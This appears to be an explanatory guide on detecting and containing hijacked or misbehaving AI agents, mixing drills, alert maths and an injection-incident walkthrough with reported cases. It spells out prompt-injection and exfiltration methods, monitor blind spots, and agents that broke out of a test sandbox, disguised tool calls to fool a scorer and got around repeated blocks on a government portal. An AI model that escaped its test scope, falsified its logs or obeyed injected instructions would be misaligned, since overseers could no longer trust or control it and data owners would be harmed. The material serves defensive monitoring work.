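The easiest test is a replay, which runs the alert rules over past records day by day, with each day's rules based only on earlier data. If the owner set a limit from all 50 days and then tested it on the same days, the result would look too good, because the busiest days would already have raised the limit. Setting the rules from the first 25 working days and replaying the other 25 is a fairer test.

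The owner can predict roughly what the replay should find. The documentation agent reaches 30 pages on about 1% of normal days, so most replays of 25 days would raise no page-count alert. The first-seen test should flag somewhat fewer than 150 domains, and a far higher number may mean the rule is faulty. Someone has to look at each alert before counting it as false, because the old logs may contain an attack that nobody noticed.

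If the page limit raises no alerts in a replay of 25 days, that is only weak evidence that it works well, because its true rate of false alerts could still be as high as 11% of days. But the owner can repeat the replay whenever a rule changes and compare the old and new versions on the same days. Some products offer a similar test on live activity. Microsoft, for example, advises customers to start access policies for agents in report-only mode, which records what a policy would have blocked without blocking it.

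### Planting harmless events

To measure how quickly people respond, which a replay can't do, the owner needs a test workspace. This is a copy of the wiki with invented pages and separate accounts. The test agent should start with the real agent's baseline, or every space and domain will count as first-seen. Its alerts should go through the usual system to the usual people. A coordinator keeps a private list of the planted events, with times and page titles, so that nobody dismisses a real alert as part of the drill.

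A script then uses the test agent's credential to create a burst of pages, write one page in an unlisted space, and open an address on a domain that the company owns but the agent has never used. Because the company owns the domain, it can check the server's log to find out whether the request arrived. Suppose the drill gives these results:

| Planted event | Logged | Flagged | Seen by a person | Stopped |
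|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 pages at five a minute, from 10:00:00 | Within 2 seconds | 10:05:48, at the 30th page | 10:21 | 10:08:00, by a cap of 40 pages a day |
| One page in Finance, 11:00:00 | Within 2 seconds | Never | Never | At once, by the wiki's permissions |
| Request to the unused domain, 13:00:00 | Within 1 second | 13:00:01 | 16:40 | Never |

The cap contained the burst, but nobody read the alert for 15 minutes. The wiki refused the Finance page, but the alert rule counted only successful writes, so nobody learned of the attempt. Microsoft Defender can have the same gap. Microsoft warns that if a customer hasn't connected Defender to Microsoft 365, Defender still blocks suspicious actions by agents, but the alerts don't appear in its portal. The request to the new domain was added to a list that staff read late in the afternoon. That may be soon enough for an address with no private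 data in it, but the owner should choose the delay deliberately.

Microsoft's *Incident response readiness for AI systems* recommends at least one exercise a year that covers a problem specific to AI. The alerts need testing more often than that, because a new model or a renamed log field can break them in a day. The test script takes almost no effort to run, so the owner can run it after every change and involve the staff a few times a year.

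### What 30 successes prove

If the owner plants 30 events over several drills and the alerts catch all of them, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 10%, by the rule of three. A detector that misses one event in ten would catch 30 in a row about 4% of the time. If the alerts missed one of the 30, the true rate could be as high as 15%. The owner would need to plant about 300 events, and the alerts would have to catch them all, to be 95% confident that the miss rate is below 1%.

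The 10% figure applies to all kinds of event combined. If the 30 events are ten bursts, ten Finance pages and ten web requests, the miss rate for any one kind could be as high as 26%. The calculation also assumes that each event is a separate test. Sending the same request to the same domain 30 times tests a fixed rule only once, so the owner should vary the domain, the time of day, the titles and the speed of the burst.

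The script makes the tool calls itself, so it tests the alerts but not the agent. To find out whether the agent would follow a hidden instruction, the owner has to plant one in a test ticket and repeat the test, since a model may refuse an instruction once and follow it the next time. Microsoft's *Introducing RAMPART and Clarity* (2026) describes RAMPART, a free tool for such tests. Developers can write a test in pytest, a common framework for testing Python programs, and run it automatically whenever they change the agent. The tool's best-developed tests cover instructions hidden in documents, emails and tickets. RAMPART checks which tools the agent called and what changed as a result. A developer could add a check that the right alert arrived.

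RAMPART can run the same test many times and apply a rule such as "safe in at least 80% of runs". An agent that is safe only 70% of the time would pass 38% of ten-run tests, but only 8% of 50-run tests. The 80% standard may be too low. An agent that just meets it would still follow one planted instruction in five, which might be tolerable if the worst result is an untidy page title, but not if a deployment key is at risk.

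Agents may also resist scripted tests more easily than a person who keeps trying. According to IT Brew's *How to catch and kill a rogue agent*, human testers at Scale AI recently got a professional services firm's agents to break their rules 68% of the time in a task with several exchanges. Scale sells such testing, and the figure comes from a single project.

### The cost of delay

Suppose a hijacked agent creates five pages a minute and a program reads the logs every 30 minutes. If the burst starts just after a run, the agent creates 150 pages before the next run. An alert limit can increase that number. If the limit is 30 pages and the program runs when the count is 29, it raises no alert, and the count reaches 179 by the next run.

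The table assumes that the burst starts just after a run, that the agent had created no pages earlier that day, and that a person takes 15 minutes to open the alert and pause the agent.

| Arrangement | Pages created |
|---|---|
| Logs read every 30 minutes, a person pauses the agent | 225 |
| Logs read every 30 minutes, software pauses the agent | 150 |
| Immediate alert at the 30th page, a person pauses the agent | 105 |
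| Cap of 60 pages a day | 60 |
| Cap of 40 pages a day | 40 |

The cap of 40 pages ends the burst after eight minutes, even if nobody is at work. The agent's ordinary pages count towards the cap, so it stops a burst sooner later in the day. After 12 ordinary pages, for example, only 28 remain. If someone needs three minutes to check and hide each page, 40 pages take two hours, compared with seven and a half hours for 150.

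A lower cap interrupts more ordinary work. Under the negative binomial model, which leaves out planned migrations, the documentation agent would need more than 40 pages on about one normal day in 2,300, or once in nine years, and more than 60 on one day in a million. A cap of 40 is still the better choice for this agent.

Microsoft's readiness guide calls for at least one containment measure that staff can carry out within 60 minutes of declaring an incident. The guide covers AI systems in general, and an hour may be reasonable for many of them. Without a page cap, this agent could create 300 pages in that time. A page cap would not slow its web requests, and one request is enough to leak a key.

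### When to stop the agent without asking

Software can pause the agent as soon as an alert goes off, or wait for a person to decide. A needless pause holds up ordinary work, while waiting gives a real attack more time. Pausing automatically is cheaper on average when

p > C / (C + L)

where p is the precision of the alert, C the cost of a needless pause and L the extra damage during the wait.

Suppose the support team loses 15 minutes of work each time the agent's writing is paused needlessly. If the agent is hijacked and has no cap, it creates 75 more pages during a 15-minute wait for a person to respond, and those take 3.75 hours to clean up. An automatic pause is therefore worthwhile if more than one alert in 16 is real (0.25 / (0.25 + 3.75)). With an alert at 30 pages and a cap of 40, the agent can add only ten more pages, which take half an hour to clean up. The threshold then rises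 to one in three, which makes it reasonable to ask a person first.

Shutting the agent down and revoking its tokens is more disruptive. If restoring everything takes three hours of work, the threshold without a cap is 44%, so someone should normally approve that step. The gateway's automatic block on known keys is at the other extreme, because a leak does its damage at once and a needless refusal does very little harm. The balance also changes with the agent's job. Stopping an agent that sends urgent faults to engineers at night could do more harm than letting it create some bad pages.

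Microsoft tells staff who respond to AI incidents that escalating late can do much more harm than escalating needlessly. A needless escalation does little harm if it only wakes a colleague, but it does more if it stops an agent that hundreds of people use. Jared Phipps of JetStream Security, which sells software for controlling agents, told IT Brew that stopping a whole system of agents because of one fault is like closing a factory because one machine has a problem. He also said that a misbehaving agent is more often stuck in a loop than carrying out an attack.

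Partial restrictions make an automatic response less disruptive. Help Net Security's *Microsoft wants to limit AI agents’ permissions when they stray from the job* (2026) describes controls Microsoft announced in October 2026. As an agent's risk rises, they can limit it to read-only access, restrict its network connections, shorten or revoke its access, or require a person's approval. At the highest risk levels, they can isolate or stop it. In Microsoft's example, an expense agent that reads suspicious instructions and attempts an unrelated action loses the right to approve expenses but can still review them.

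The pause on the documentation agent has to block outside requests as well as page creation, because the agent could still use "open URL" if only writes were blocked.

### The response in order

Microsoft advises staff to contain the harm before they investigate its cause. The first step below is a brief exception, because the activity may be a legitimate job that needs no containment.

1. Decide whether somebody requested the work. Read the request that started the session, check the release calendar and call the person who made the request. If there is no clear answer within five minutes, continue to the next step, since a pause is easy to undo.
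2. Pause writing and outside requests. Do this at the gateway or in the wiki, not through the agent's prompt. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre likewise recommends disabling an agent's tools or making them read-only, in a way that staff can reverse.
3. Revoke the agent's tokens in the services that accept them. Pausing the runtime doesn't stop a thief who has a copy. Test the old token afterwards, because some services accept one until it expires. Replace any other password or key that the agent read.
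4. Preserve the logs and everything the agent read, including web pages, which their owners can change at any time. AI Investigations, a website with a draft playbook for such cases, advises suspending the agent's program instead of killing it. It recommends saving the live session and the program's memory first, then local files, and only then the logs of outside services. It also warns against asking the agent to explain itself at this stage, because the answer would contaminate the record.
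5. Find the first odd step. Work back from the alert to the earliest action that the task doesn't explain, then search what the agent had read by that point.
6. List every page, address and credential that the agent touched. Include pages it only read, since their contents may have leaked, and check whether other agents have read its new pages. Investigators should also establish whether the agent used its access to data as expected, according to Microsoft (2026).
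7. Hide the bad pages and restore any that the agent overwrote. Don't delete them yet, because they are evidence. If a page could harm its readers, hide it as soon as possible, even before revoking the tokens.
8. Tell the people affected what the company knows, what it only suspects and what they should do. EU law generally gives a company 72 hours to notify the regulator after it becomes aware of a breach of personal data, so someone should write down that time at the start.
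9. Restart the agent with new tokens and narrower permissions, then watch it closely for a set period.

The sixth step may be the hardest to do quickly. In a survey by WanAware, which sells monitoring software, nine in ten IT managers said they could find a rogue agent, but only 26% thought they could measure its impact within minutes, according to IT Brew.

### Microsoft's response options

Microsoft divides these steps among several products. Defender detects and blocks suspicious actions, Entra manages the agents' identities, and separate control panels manage the agents themselves.

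Defender can inspect prompts, tool calls and tool results, and block a risky call before it runs. Microsoft still calls its protection for agents a preview. The default rules only record risky calls, so Scalzi recommends adding a rule that blocks them for all agents. It would be safer to review what the default rules have recorded before adding this rule. Defender also groups related alerts into an incident and shows which accounts and systems may be involved.

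Some activity may be recorded without raising an alert. Microsoft is replacing the alerts from older real-time rules with records that staff can search. Customers who relied on those alerts need a scheduled search to replace them, and can test it by planting an event.

Entra compares each agent's sign-ins and access with its usual activity and lists unusual agents in a report. Microsoft labels all of these detections "offline", meaning they don't happen in real time. From the report, an administrator can confirm that an agent is compromised or safe, dismiss the risk, or disable the agent. AdminDroid, a blog about managing Microsoft's products, also lists an option to end all of the agent's active sessions.

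| Action | Effect | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Block a tool call (Defender) | The call doesn't run | The default rules only record it |
| Confirm compromise (Entra) | Sets the agent's risk to high | Blocks access only if the customer has a policy for high-risk agents |
| Disable (Entra) | Prevents all sign-ins by the agent | Harmless work stops too |
| Confirm safe (Entra) | Clears the risk | Similar activity may not raise an alert again |
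| Dismiss risk (Entra) | Clears the risk | Similar activity still raises alerts |
| Block (Microsoft 365 admin centre) | Users can't open the agent in Teams or Copilot | The agent may still run elsewhere |
| Stop (Foundry) | Shuts down the agent's computing resources | Save the live session first |
| Delete (Microsoft 365 admin centre) | Permanently removes the agent and its files | Destroys evidence |

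The names "block" and "delete" can mislead someone in a hurry. Microsoft says that an agent blocked in the admin centre remains fully functional in Foundry, its platform for building agents, and that deleting an agent also removes all its associated files. For a first response, "disable" is better because an administrator can enable the agent again later.

"Confirm compromise" also depends on having already set up an access policy that responds to risk. Without one, Microsoft warns, a compromised agent can keep using the company's data indefinitely, even after Entra has flagged it.

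Disabling one agent may not be enough if the attacker controls its blueprint, the template from which a company creates agent identities. Microsoft's *Disable agent identities in your tenant* says administrators can disable blueprints as well as individual agents, and Datadog Security Labs' instructions for responding to a compromise cover both. If the attacker has taken over an employee's account, staff can use the Defender incident to revoke that person's session and force a password reset, as Microsoft Mechanics' *Agent 365* demonstrates.

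### An alert at 14:02

On Thursday 22 October 2026, the documentation agent has an alert limit of 30 pages a day and a cap of 40. At 14:02:12 it creates its 30th page of the day, and the analyst on duty receives an alert. The log of the session contains these lines:

| Time | Step | Tool | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13:56:31 | 1 | Read ticket | Ticket 50802 | Success |
| 13:56:44 | 2 | Search wiki | "export timeout" | 3 pages |
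| 13:57:02 | 3 | Open URL | signin-check.example, linked in the ticket | Success, first-seen domain |
| 13:57:30 | 4 | Create page | Support, "Fixing export timeouts" | Page 8861 |
| 13:57:43 | 5 | Search wiki | "product list" | 1 page |
| 13:58:00 | 6 | Create page | Support, "Sign-in check: Reports" | Page 8862 |
| 14:02:12 | 27 | Create page | Support, "Sign-in check: Billing" | Page 8883; alert |
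| 14:04:12 | 37 | Create page | Support, "Sign-in check: Archive" | Page 8893 |
| 14:04:24 | 38 | Create page | Support, "Sign-in check: Search" | Refused; cap of 40 |

The analyst opens the alert at 14:07, after the cap has stopped the burst. She has to find out whether anyone asked for these pages. The session began when E. Marsh, a support engineer, asked for one page about export timeouts, and the calendar shows no migration. Marsh confirms by phone that she wanted only one page.

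At 14:09 the analyst pauses writes and outside requests at the gateway and suspends the session. She opens one of the new pages and finds a link that asks readers to confirm their password at signin-check.example. Employees could be reading the pages, so she hides all 32 at 14:11. At 14:13 she revokes the wiki token and checks that the wiki rejects it.

By 14:25 she has saved the trace, the gateway's log, the wiki's audit log, the ticket and the text that the agent received from signin-check.example. That text matters most because when she has the page reopened from an isolated computer at 14:30, it shows only harmless advice about exports. The attacker has either changed the page or shows different visitors different text.

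Step 5, the search for a product list, is the first action that the task doesn't explain. The saved text from step 3 contains an instruction to find all the company's products and create a sign-in page for each. The ticket contains only the link. The analyst searches the other tickets for the link, finds it in two that the agent hasn't yet processed, and quarantines all three tickets.

Next she checks how far the damage goes. The traces and the wiki's audit log both contain 40 new pages for the day, so there is no sign that anyone used the token elsewhere. The agent read no passwords or keys, and it contacted no other outside site in that session. The wiki's records show that three employees opened one of the malicious pages before 14:11. She calls them at 14:45. One has entered her password on the attacker's site, so the analyst resets it, ends her active sessions and checks her account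 for unfamiliar sign-ins.

The agent restarts at 17:00 with a new token and two new restrictions. It can no longer open links from customers' tickets unless they lead to the company's own sites, and it needs an engineer's approval to open a sixth page in any session. The second restriction would have stopped this attack at 13:58:48, after the agent had opened the requested page and four malicious ones.

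Before the restart, the owner tests both rules in the test workspace. With the old permissions, the agent follows the attacker's instruction in 11 of 30 runs, so an owner who ran the test only once would have missed the problem 63% of the time. With the new permissions, the agent never opens the page. When the owner puts the same instruction directly in a ticket, the agent follows it in 9 of 30 runs, and the page rule stops it each time. The owner keeps both tests and runs them after every change to the agent.

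The analyst leaves the case open for ten working days, with instructions to close it if no further ticket contains the link and the daily log comparison finds no unexplained pages. She closes it on 5 November, and the attack day stays out of the baseline.

### The same alert during a migration

Suppose Marsh had asked the agent to copy 180 old troubleshooting pages into Support, and nobody had told the analyst. The alert at 14:02 would then have had a legitimate cause, but the page count, speed and space would have been the same as in the attack. TechInformed describes a similar problem in a Microsoft playbook, which treats more than 50 Copilot events per user in an hour as worth checking, even though automated work or testing can produce as many.

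The trace looks different because the session starts with Marsh's request for 180 pages, each new title matches an old one, and the agent hasn't contacted any outside site. Marsh confirms the request at 14:08. The analyst also calls Marsh's manager, because Marsh could be misusing the agent or someone else could be using her account. The manager confirms the migration at 14:12.

The cap has stopped the agent with 148 pages still to copy. The analyst raises the cap to 190 for the rest of the day, for this session and the Support space only. The agent resumes at 14:15 and finishes at about 14:45. The false alarm has delayed the agent by about ten minutes and led to a few phone calls, which would have been unnecessary if the team had announced the migration.

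The other alerts stay on throughout. The agent is now reading 180 old pages, any of which could contain a hidden instruction, so permission to copy them shouldn't cover a request to a new domain or a page in Finance. The analyst also records the alert as harmless but worth raising again, the equivalent of "dismiss risk" in Entra. If she marked this kind of burst as safe, a later burst that nobody had asked for might not raise an alert.

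## What monitoring misses

The attack of 22 October triggered an alert because the hidden instruction was to create a page about every product. If it had been to create one false page in Support, the day's page count would have been normal and the analyst would have received no alert. In other cases, the evidence is on another company's servers, or people receive an alert in time but let the activity continue.

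### Harm that fits the baseline

Suppose an agent writes a false wiki page containing a fix for blank exports that also deletes the customer's old reports. The agent reads a ticket, searches the wiki and creates one page in its usual space. Every measurement is normal because the harm is in the page's text.

Repeating the attack wouldn't make it much easier to detect from the counts. If the agent created one extra page every working day, its average would rise from 12 to 13. With a standard deviation of 6, an average over n days has a standard error (its typical chance variation) of 6/√n. A rise of one page equals three standard errors when

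3 × 6 / √n = 1, so n = 324

That is about 15 months of working days, and few agents keep the same model and prompt for that long.

A single web request can also do all its damage before anyone reads an alert, and an attacker who knows what a monitor flags can avoid an alert by sending the request to an approved site. Willison's *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* describes a leak that researchers at Noma Security found in Salesforce's AgentForce in 2025. Salesforce's list of trusted sites still included a domain whose registration had expired, so the researchers registered it and received customer data there. Salesforce corrected the list and restricted the links its agent could produce. In January 2026 PromptArmor showed that files could leave Claude Cowork, Anthropic's office agent, through Anthropic's own domain, which was approved by default.

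Somebody has to read the pages to find a false one. The documentation agent creates about 60 a week, so a reviewer who reads ten at random has a one in six chance of seeing a particular page. Reading all 60 takes three hours at three minutes each. A quicker option is to hold only the pages that could do serious damage, such as those about payments, passwords or deleting data, until someone who knows the product approves them. Readers would report some of the other errors if every page had a "report a problem" link, but only after coming across them.

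To detect data theft, an agent's owner can set a tripwire, a decoy that no legitimate task needs. OpenAI is adding tripwires to its research systems after the Hugging Face incident. The documentation agent's owner could put an invented deployment key in the wiki and have the deployment system raise an alert if anyone tries to use it. The alert would have very few harmless causes. But it would come after the leak, and an attacker who took customers' names without using the key wouldn't trigger it.

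### Requests from another company's servers

A company can only monitor requests that pass through systems it controls or whose records it receives. ShadowLeak, a flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research agent, exposed an employee's data through a request that the company could not monitor. Deep Research can search a user's email and the web to write a report. Researchers at the security firm Radware sent a user an email containing instructions hidden in white text on a white background. When the user asked the agent to summarise the inbox, the agent read the instructions, found the employee's name and address, and put them in a request to the researchers' server. OpenAI appears to have later used the same email as its example of an injection that resembles social engineering.

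The ShadowLeak attack sent its request from OpenAI's cloud. According to The Record's *OpenAI fixes zero-click ShadowLeak vulnerability affecting ChatGPT Deep Research agent*, the researchers said it left no evidence on the customer's network and was almost impossible for a business customer to detect. The user didn't need to open the email or click anything.

Radware reported the flaw on 18 June 2025. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaw by early August and marked the case as resolved on 3 September. Radware knew of no real attack that used the flaw, but that is less reassuring than usual because victims would have had little evidence to find. OpenAI's records would be a much better place to look for signs of an attack.

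If the company replaced its documentation agent with one that ran on a provider's servers, the wiki's audit log would still show every new page and its space, so the limits on page counts and the list of expected spaces would keep working. But the gateway would have no record of the agent's web requests, so all five tests for unfamiliar addresses would stop working. The Rovo leak involved the same weakness.

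Before moving the agent, the company should ask whether the provider supplies a log of every address the agent requests, and how quickly the log arrives. If the provider doesn't supply one, the company has to limit the damage in advance by giving the agent access to fewer documents. The decoy key is still useful because the company controls the system where a thief would try it.

Some providers also let customers restrict outgoing requests. In June 2026 OpenAI began offering Lockdown Mode in ChatGPT, which limits requests that could carry sensitive data to an attacker. Hidden instructions can still affect the answer. Willison likes that the mode relies on fixed rules, because a hidden instruction can't change them. He also infers that ChatGPT's default settings don't protect reliably against a determined attacker. OpenAI's security chief says the mode suits people at higher risk, since it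 makes the product less useful.

### Who noticed the Hugging Face intrusion

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 while they were taking a test of hacking ability. They were looking for ways to get a passing score. No outsider had hijacked them, though some may have treated requests from other agents as instructions. The case is therefore evidence about how quickly people notice odd behaviour, not about prompt injection.

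OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 gives most of the dates in this table.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who noticed | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | Agents exchanged notes through an internal software store and reached the internet | A team at OpenAI | OpenAI reports none |
| 27 June | Agents probed OpenAI's internal network | OpenAI, from an automated alert | On-call staff traced the activity to the hacking test and let it run |
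| 5 July | The software store had failed under the agents' activity | OpenAI, from an automated alert | Staff found the tampering, took the store offline and blocked the known routes; testing resumed on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Agents ran commands on Hugging Face's servers | Hugging Face | It cut off their access on 13 July |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced the attack | OpenAI, as a customer | It asked whether the attack had affected its own data |
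| 19 July | Agents made unusual calls to OpenAI's internal systems | OpenAI, from an automated alert at 12:03 UTC | Staff began stopping the test at 17:37 |
| 20 July | Stolen Hugging Face credentials turned up in files the agents had stored | OpenAI's investigators | They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of the credentials after the attack |

Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, points out that OpenAI discovered its own part in the attack only through that last exchange. That was a week after Hugging Face shut the agents out. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* had reported a similar delay, citing unnamed people familiar with the investigation.

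The monitoring software raised the 27 June alert two weeks before the break-in, and the on-call staff correctly identified the cause. They probably let the test continue because agents in a hacking test are expected to behave like hackers. Knowing that work is authorised removed most of Snowflake's false alarms, but here the same knowledge seems to have made a real warning look harmless. The test authorised attacks on assigned targets, which did not include OpenAI's internal network.

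The analyst monitoring the documentation agent could make the same mistake during a migration. Marsh's request for 180 pages explains a burst of activity in Support, but not a connection to a new domain. Before closing an alert, the analyst should check that Marsh's request covers the action that triggered the alert.

Information also stayed with the people who first found it. A team saw agents passing notes in May, and on-call staff saw it again in June. Yet OpenAI says that in early July the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents weren't aware of this channel and its significance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

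The response on 19 July was also slow compared with the agents. The first steps to stop the test came five hours and 34 minutes after the alert. At 14:43, less than three hours after the alert, the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. OpenAI's new limits allow 30 minutes to notify staff and another 30 to rule out a severe alert or pause the activity. Under those limits, the pause would have come by 13:03, an hour and 40 minutes before the agents read the secrets. OpenAI is also working on software that would end a test if the people it pages don't respond.

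OpenAI claims that its current monitoring, which examines the agents' written reasoning as well as their actions, would have paged its security team more than a day before the break-in. The claim is plausible, because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI made it after studying the incident, and gives no false alarm rate. An earlier alert would have helped only if the people who received it had stopped the test, which they didn't do in June.

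Hugging Face noticed sooner, although it knew nothing about the test. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that a language model sorts the company's security records to separate real signs from daily noise. Several related signs together revealed the intrusion. The agents first ran a command on Hugging Face's servers at 16:07 UTC on Saturday 11 July. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* puts their last recorded action about 46 hours later, at 14:14 on Monday, after the security team had cut off network access. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day, which suggests that the weekend had slowed its response.

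### Records that are too large to read

Good records can still take a long time to understand. Hugging Face had more than 17,000 recorded events from the attack, and language models helped its staff reconstruct the sequence in hours instead of the usual days. The staff first tried commercial models, but safety filters blocked their requests because they contained attack commands, even though the staff were investigating an attack. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, which it could run on its own computers. This also kept the stolen credentials inside the company.

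Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the agents' conduct for METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models. They had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 records of individual runs, many of them millions of tokens long. They spent six days at OpenAI and used about $400,000 in free computing credits from the company.

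Wijk and colleagues estimate that their run records covered a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the main message board. The records showed roughly when each run started and ended, but not when the agent took each action, so the investigators had to reconstruct those times. They checked their method against exact times for 20 tool calls.

Some agents also tried to falsify their own records because they wrongly believed the test's scorer would check them. About 7% of the records contained tool calls that an agent had successfully disguised, all in small experiments that were easy to spot. But OpenAI's report says none of the attempts OpenAI observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The two reports may refer to different logs. Either way, relying on a single record of an agent's actions would be risky. For the documentation agent, the wiki's audit log provides an independent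 check on the trace.

The investigators couldn't read everything, so they had AI agents do much of the analysis. One agent overlooked a large amount of data when preparing an early chart, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. The agents also tended to accept explanations in the records they read, which could make bad behaviour look more reasonable. Wijk and colleagues expect they missed other errors. They also did not examine how OpenAI detected or investigated the incident, so the dates in the table come largely from OpenAI's own account.

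A person can read the documentation agent's 12 sessions a day, so its owner hardly has this problem. A company with 10,000 sessions a day should choose a model for investigations in advance and try it on a sample log that contains an attack. That way, if the model refuses the task, the company finds out before a real incident.

### Eighty-four days to tell Australia

On 18 June 2026, or early on 19 June in Australia, another of OpenAI's agents got past the restrictions on an Australian government portal for statistics about Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It retrieved both public and non-public files. OpenAI had asked it to research medical spending, and no outsider had hijacked it. OpenAI later said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patients' records or personal information.

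Documents released by the Australian government show how long each step took. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* gives these dates:

- OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, up to 55 days after the access. It found the incident in a review of billions of past training and evaluation runs.
- OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, on 10 September, 29 days later.
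- The agency's security staff read the email on 11 September, almost 36 hours after it arrived in an inbox for reports from the public.
- The Prime Minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator learned of the incident nine days after the email.

Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) reports that OpenAI had intended to send a full account once its investigation was complete, and now says it should have shared its first findings sooner. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reports that, according to the minister for the public service, staff checked the inbox once a day and it tended to attract hoaxes. A company that uses an outside provider's agent can avoid a similar delay by giving the provider an address that reaches the analyst on duty and testing that address during drills.

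Warning signs were probably visible on the first day, since Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the agent had run into repeated blocks and got around them. An alert on repeated refusals might have drawn attention to the run while it was still going. The documentation agent's owner added such an alert after the drill in which nobody learned that access to the Finance page had been refused.

The 55-day delay also matters when deciding how long to keep records. OpenAI could find the access in August because it still had records from June. If, after four weeks, the documentation agent's owner deleted the text the agent had read, anyone investigating an attack discovered after eight weeks would have the web requests and page numbers but not the hidden instruction. Keeping restricted copies for 90 days would cover a delay like OpenAI's, but it would also mean storing customers' personal data for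 longer.

OpenAI's rules for disclosing such cases also seem to allow delay. On 16 September, six days after the email, it published a framework for reporting misalignment (cases where a model acts against its developers' intentions), together with six reports. None appeared to mention the Australian incident, according to Tom's Hardware. The framework puts cases that affect a third party on a "Slow Track", although OpenAI intends to publish an initial notice as soon as possible. Customers therefore can't rely on a provider's public reports for early warning.

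### Removing the route or watching the agent

Willison argues that owners should rely on limiting what an agent can do. He uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. He thinks the only reliable way to prevent data theft is to remove one of the three, and that external communication is usually the easiest to remove.

He objects to filters that stop most attacks because an attacker can keep trying. In his words, "99% is a failing grade" in application security. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

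1 − 0.99ⁿ

This reaches 50% after 69 attempts and 63% after 100.

Security firms that sell behavioural monitoring reach a different conclusion. Carignan's *When Guardrails Break* (2026), written for one such firm, Darktrace, argues that preventive controls are necessary but insufficient, because an agent may respond differently to the same input and may combine permitted actions into a harmful result. She wants software to learn what is normal for each agent and interrupt only the risky action, since stopping a whole agent can disrupt the business. She also warns that inaccurate alerts merely move work from one person to another.

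Recent results for filters are better than Willison's 99%. In July 2026 an outside firm tested Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in "auto mode", where software decides whether to allow each action. None of 720 attempted injections succeeded against three recent models. By the rule of three, the true success rate could be as high as 0.4%. The attempts came from only 72 scenarios, and if attempts within a scenario tend to have the same result, the limit is closer to 4%. In a separate test, 1,053 paid participants refused a clearly dangerous command 13.6% of the time, while auto mode would have blocked 89% of such commands. Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constant requests for approval, but he wants more independent tests and doubts that auto mode could detect a malicious software package that an agent has a plausible reason to install.

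Monitoring can make an imperfect filter more useful if every blocked attempt raises an alert. Suppose the filter stops 99% of attempts and the owner shuts the attacker out after the fifth. The chance that at least one of those five succeeds is 4.9%, compared with 63% for an attacker who can try 100 times. This holds only if the owner receives and acts on the alerts before the sixth attempt. These alerts offer no protection against an attacker who succeeds on the first attempt.

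Carignan's objection applies less to Willison's own remedy of removing tools, because an agent without an "open URL" tool can't use it, however it interprets an instruction. But a company may think it has closed every route out when one remains. OpenAI acknowledges that its test agents had no direct internet access but got out through the shared software store. Monitoring can reveal such a mistake. The documentation agent is easier to confine because it has four fixed tools and can't run commands.

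Carignan cites the Hugging Face incident in support of behavioural monitoring. Vectra AI's *An autonomous AI agent compromised Hugging Face* goes further and says detection worked, since Hugging Face and OpenAI each caught the activity independently. Vectra AI, like Carignan's company, sells detection software. Its claim is fair for Hugging Face, which used detection to end the attack, although only after the agents had taken data and credentials. The claim overstates OpenAI's success, because OpenAI's alert on 19 July came six days after the intrusion had ended. The June alert is better evidence for Carignan's case for automatic containment than for detection alone.

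The Australian Signals Directorate, a government agency with no product to sell, recommends isolating agents and requiring human approval for sensitive actions, as well as continuous monitoring and detailed logs, according to GovTech Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence*.

### Both approaches on the documentation agent

The documentation agent has all three parts of Willison's combination. It can't do its job without tickets, which are untrusted. The owner could limit its searches to pages that customers can already read, which would keep it from finding the deployment key, but the tickets themselves contain customers' names and complaints. Removing "open URL" is the simplest change. The table compares it with the alerts and caps from earlier sections.

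| Harm | Without "open URL" | With alerts and caps |
|---|---|---|
| The agent sends the deployment key to collect.example | Prevented | Blocked if the gateway recognises the key; otherwise flagged after the loss |
| The agent creates a burst of fake sign-in pages | Prevented if the instruction is on an outside site, but not if it is in the ticket | Flagged at 30 pages and stopped at 40 |
| The agent creates one false page in Support | Prevented only if the instruction is on an outside site | Not flagged |

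Willison's approach is clearly better for the deployment key, because it doesn't have to recognise the key or react in time. When the instruction is in the ticket, monitoring is better for the burst. Neither reliably prevents the single false page, so the owner still needs someone to read the pages that could do serious damage.

Removing the tool would affect the 30% of sessions that open a web address, or about four a day. The company could keep copies of its suppliers' manuals on its own network and let the agent search those. Engineers would have to open any other links themselves. If that takes five minutes per session, it adds about 20 minutes of work a day, which is reasonable given that the agent can read deployment keys.

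The agent could still send data out through the pages it creates if outsiders can read them or if they load outside images. For a similar attack on Atlassian's connection, Willison recommends in *Cato CTRL™ Threat Research* that a person confirm any reply an attacker could see before the agent posts it. The documentation agent's owner can apply the same rule to pages that outsiders can read, and keep the image block and the alert on a page's audience.
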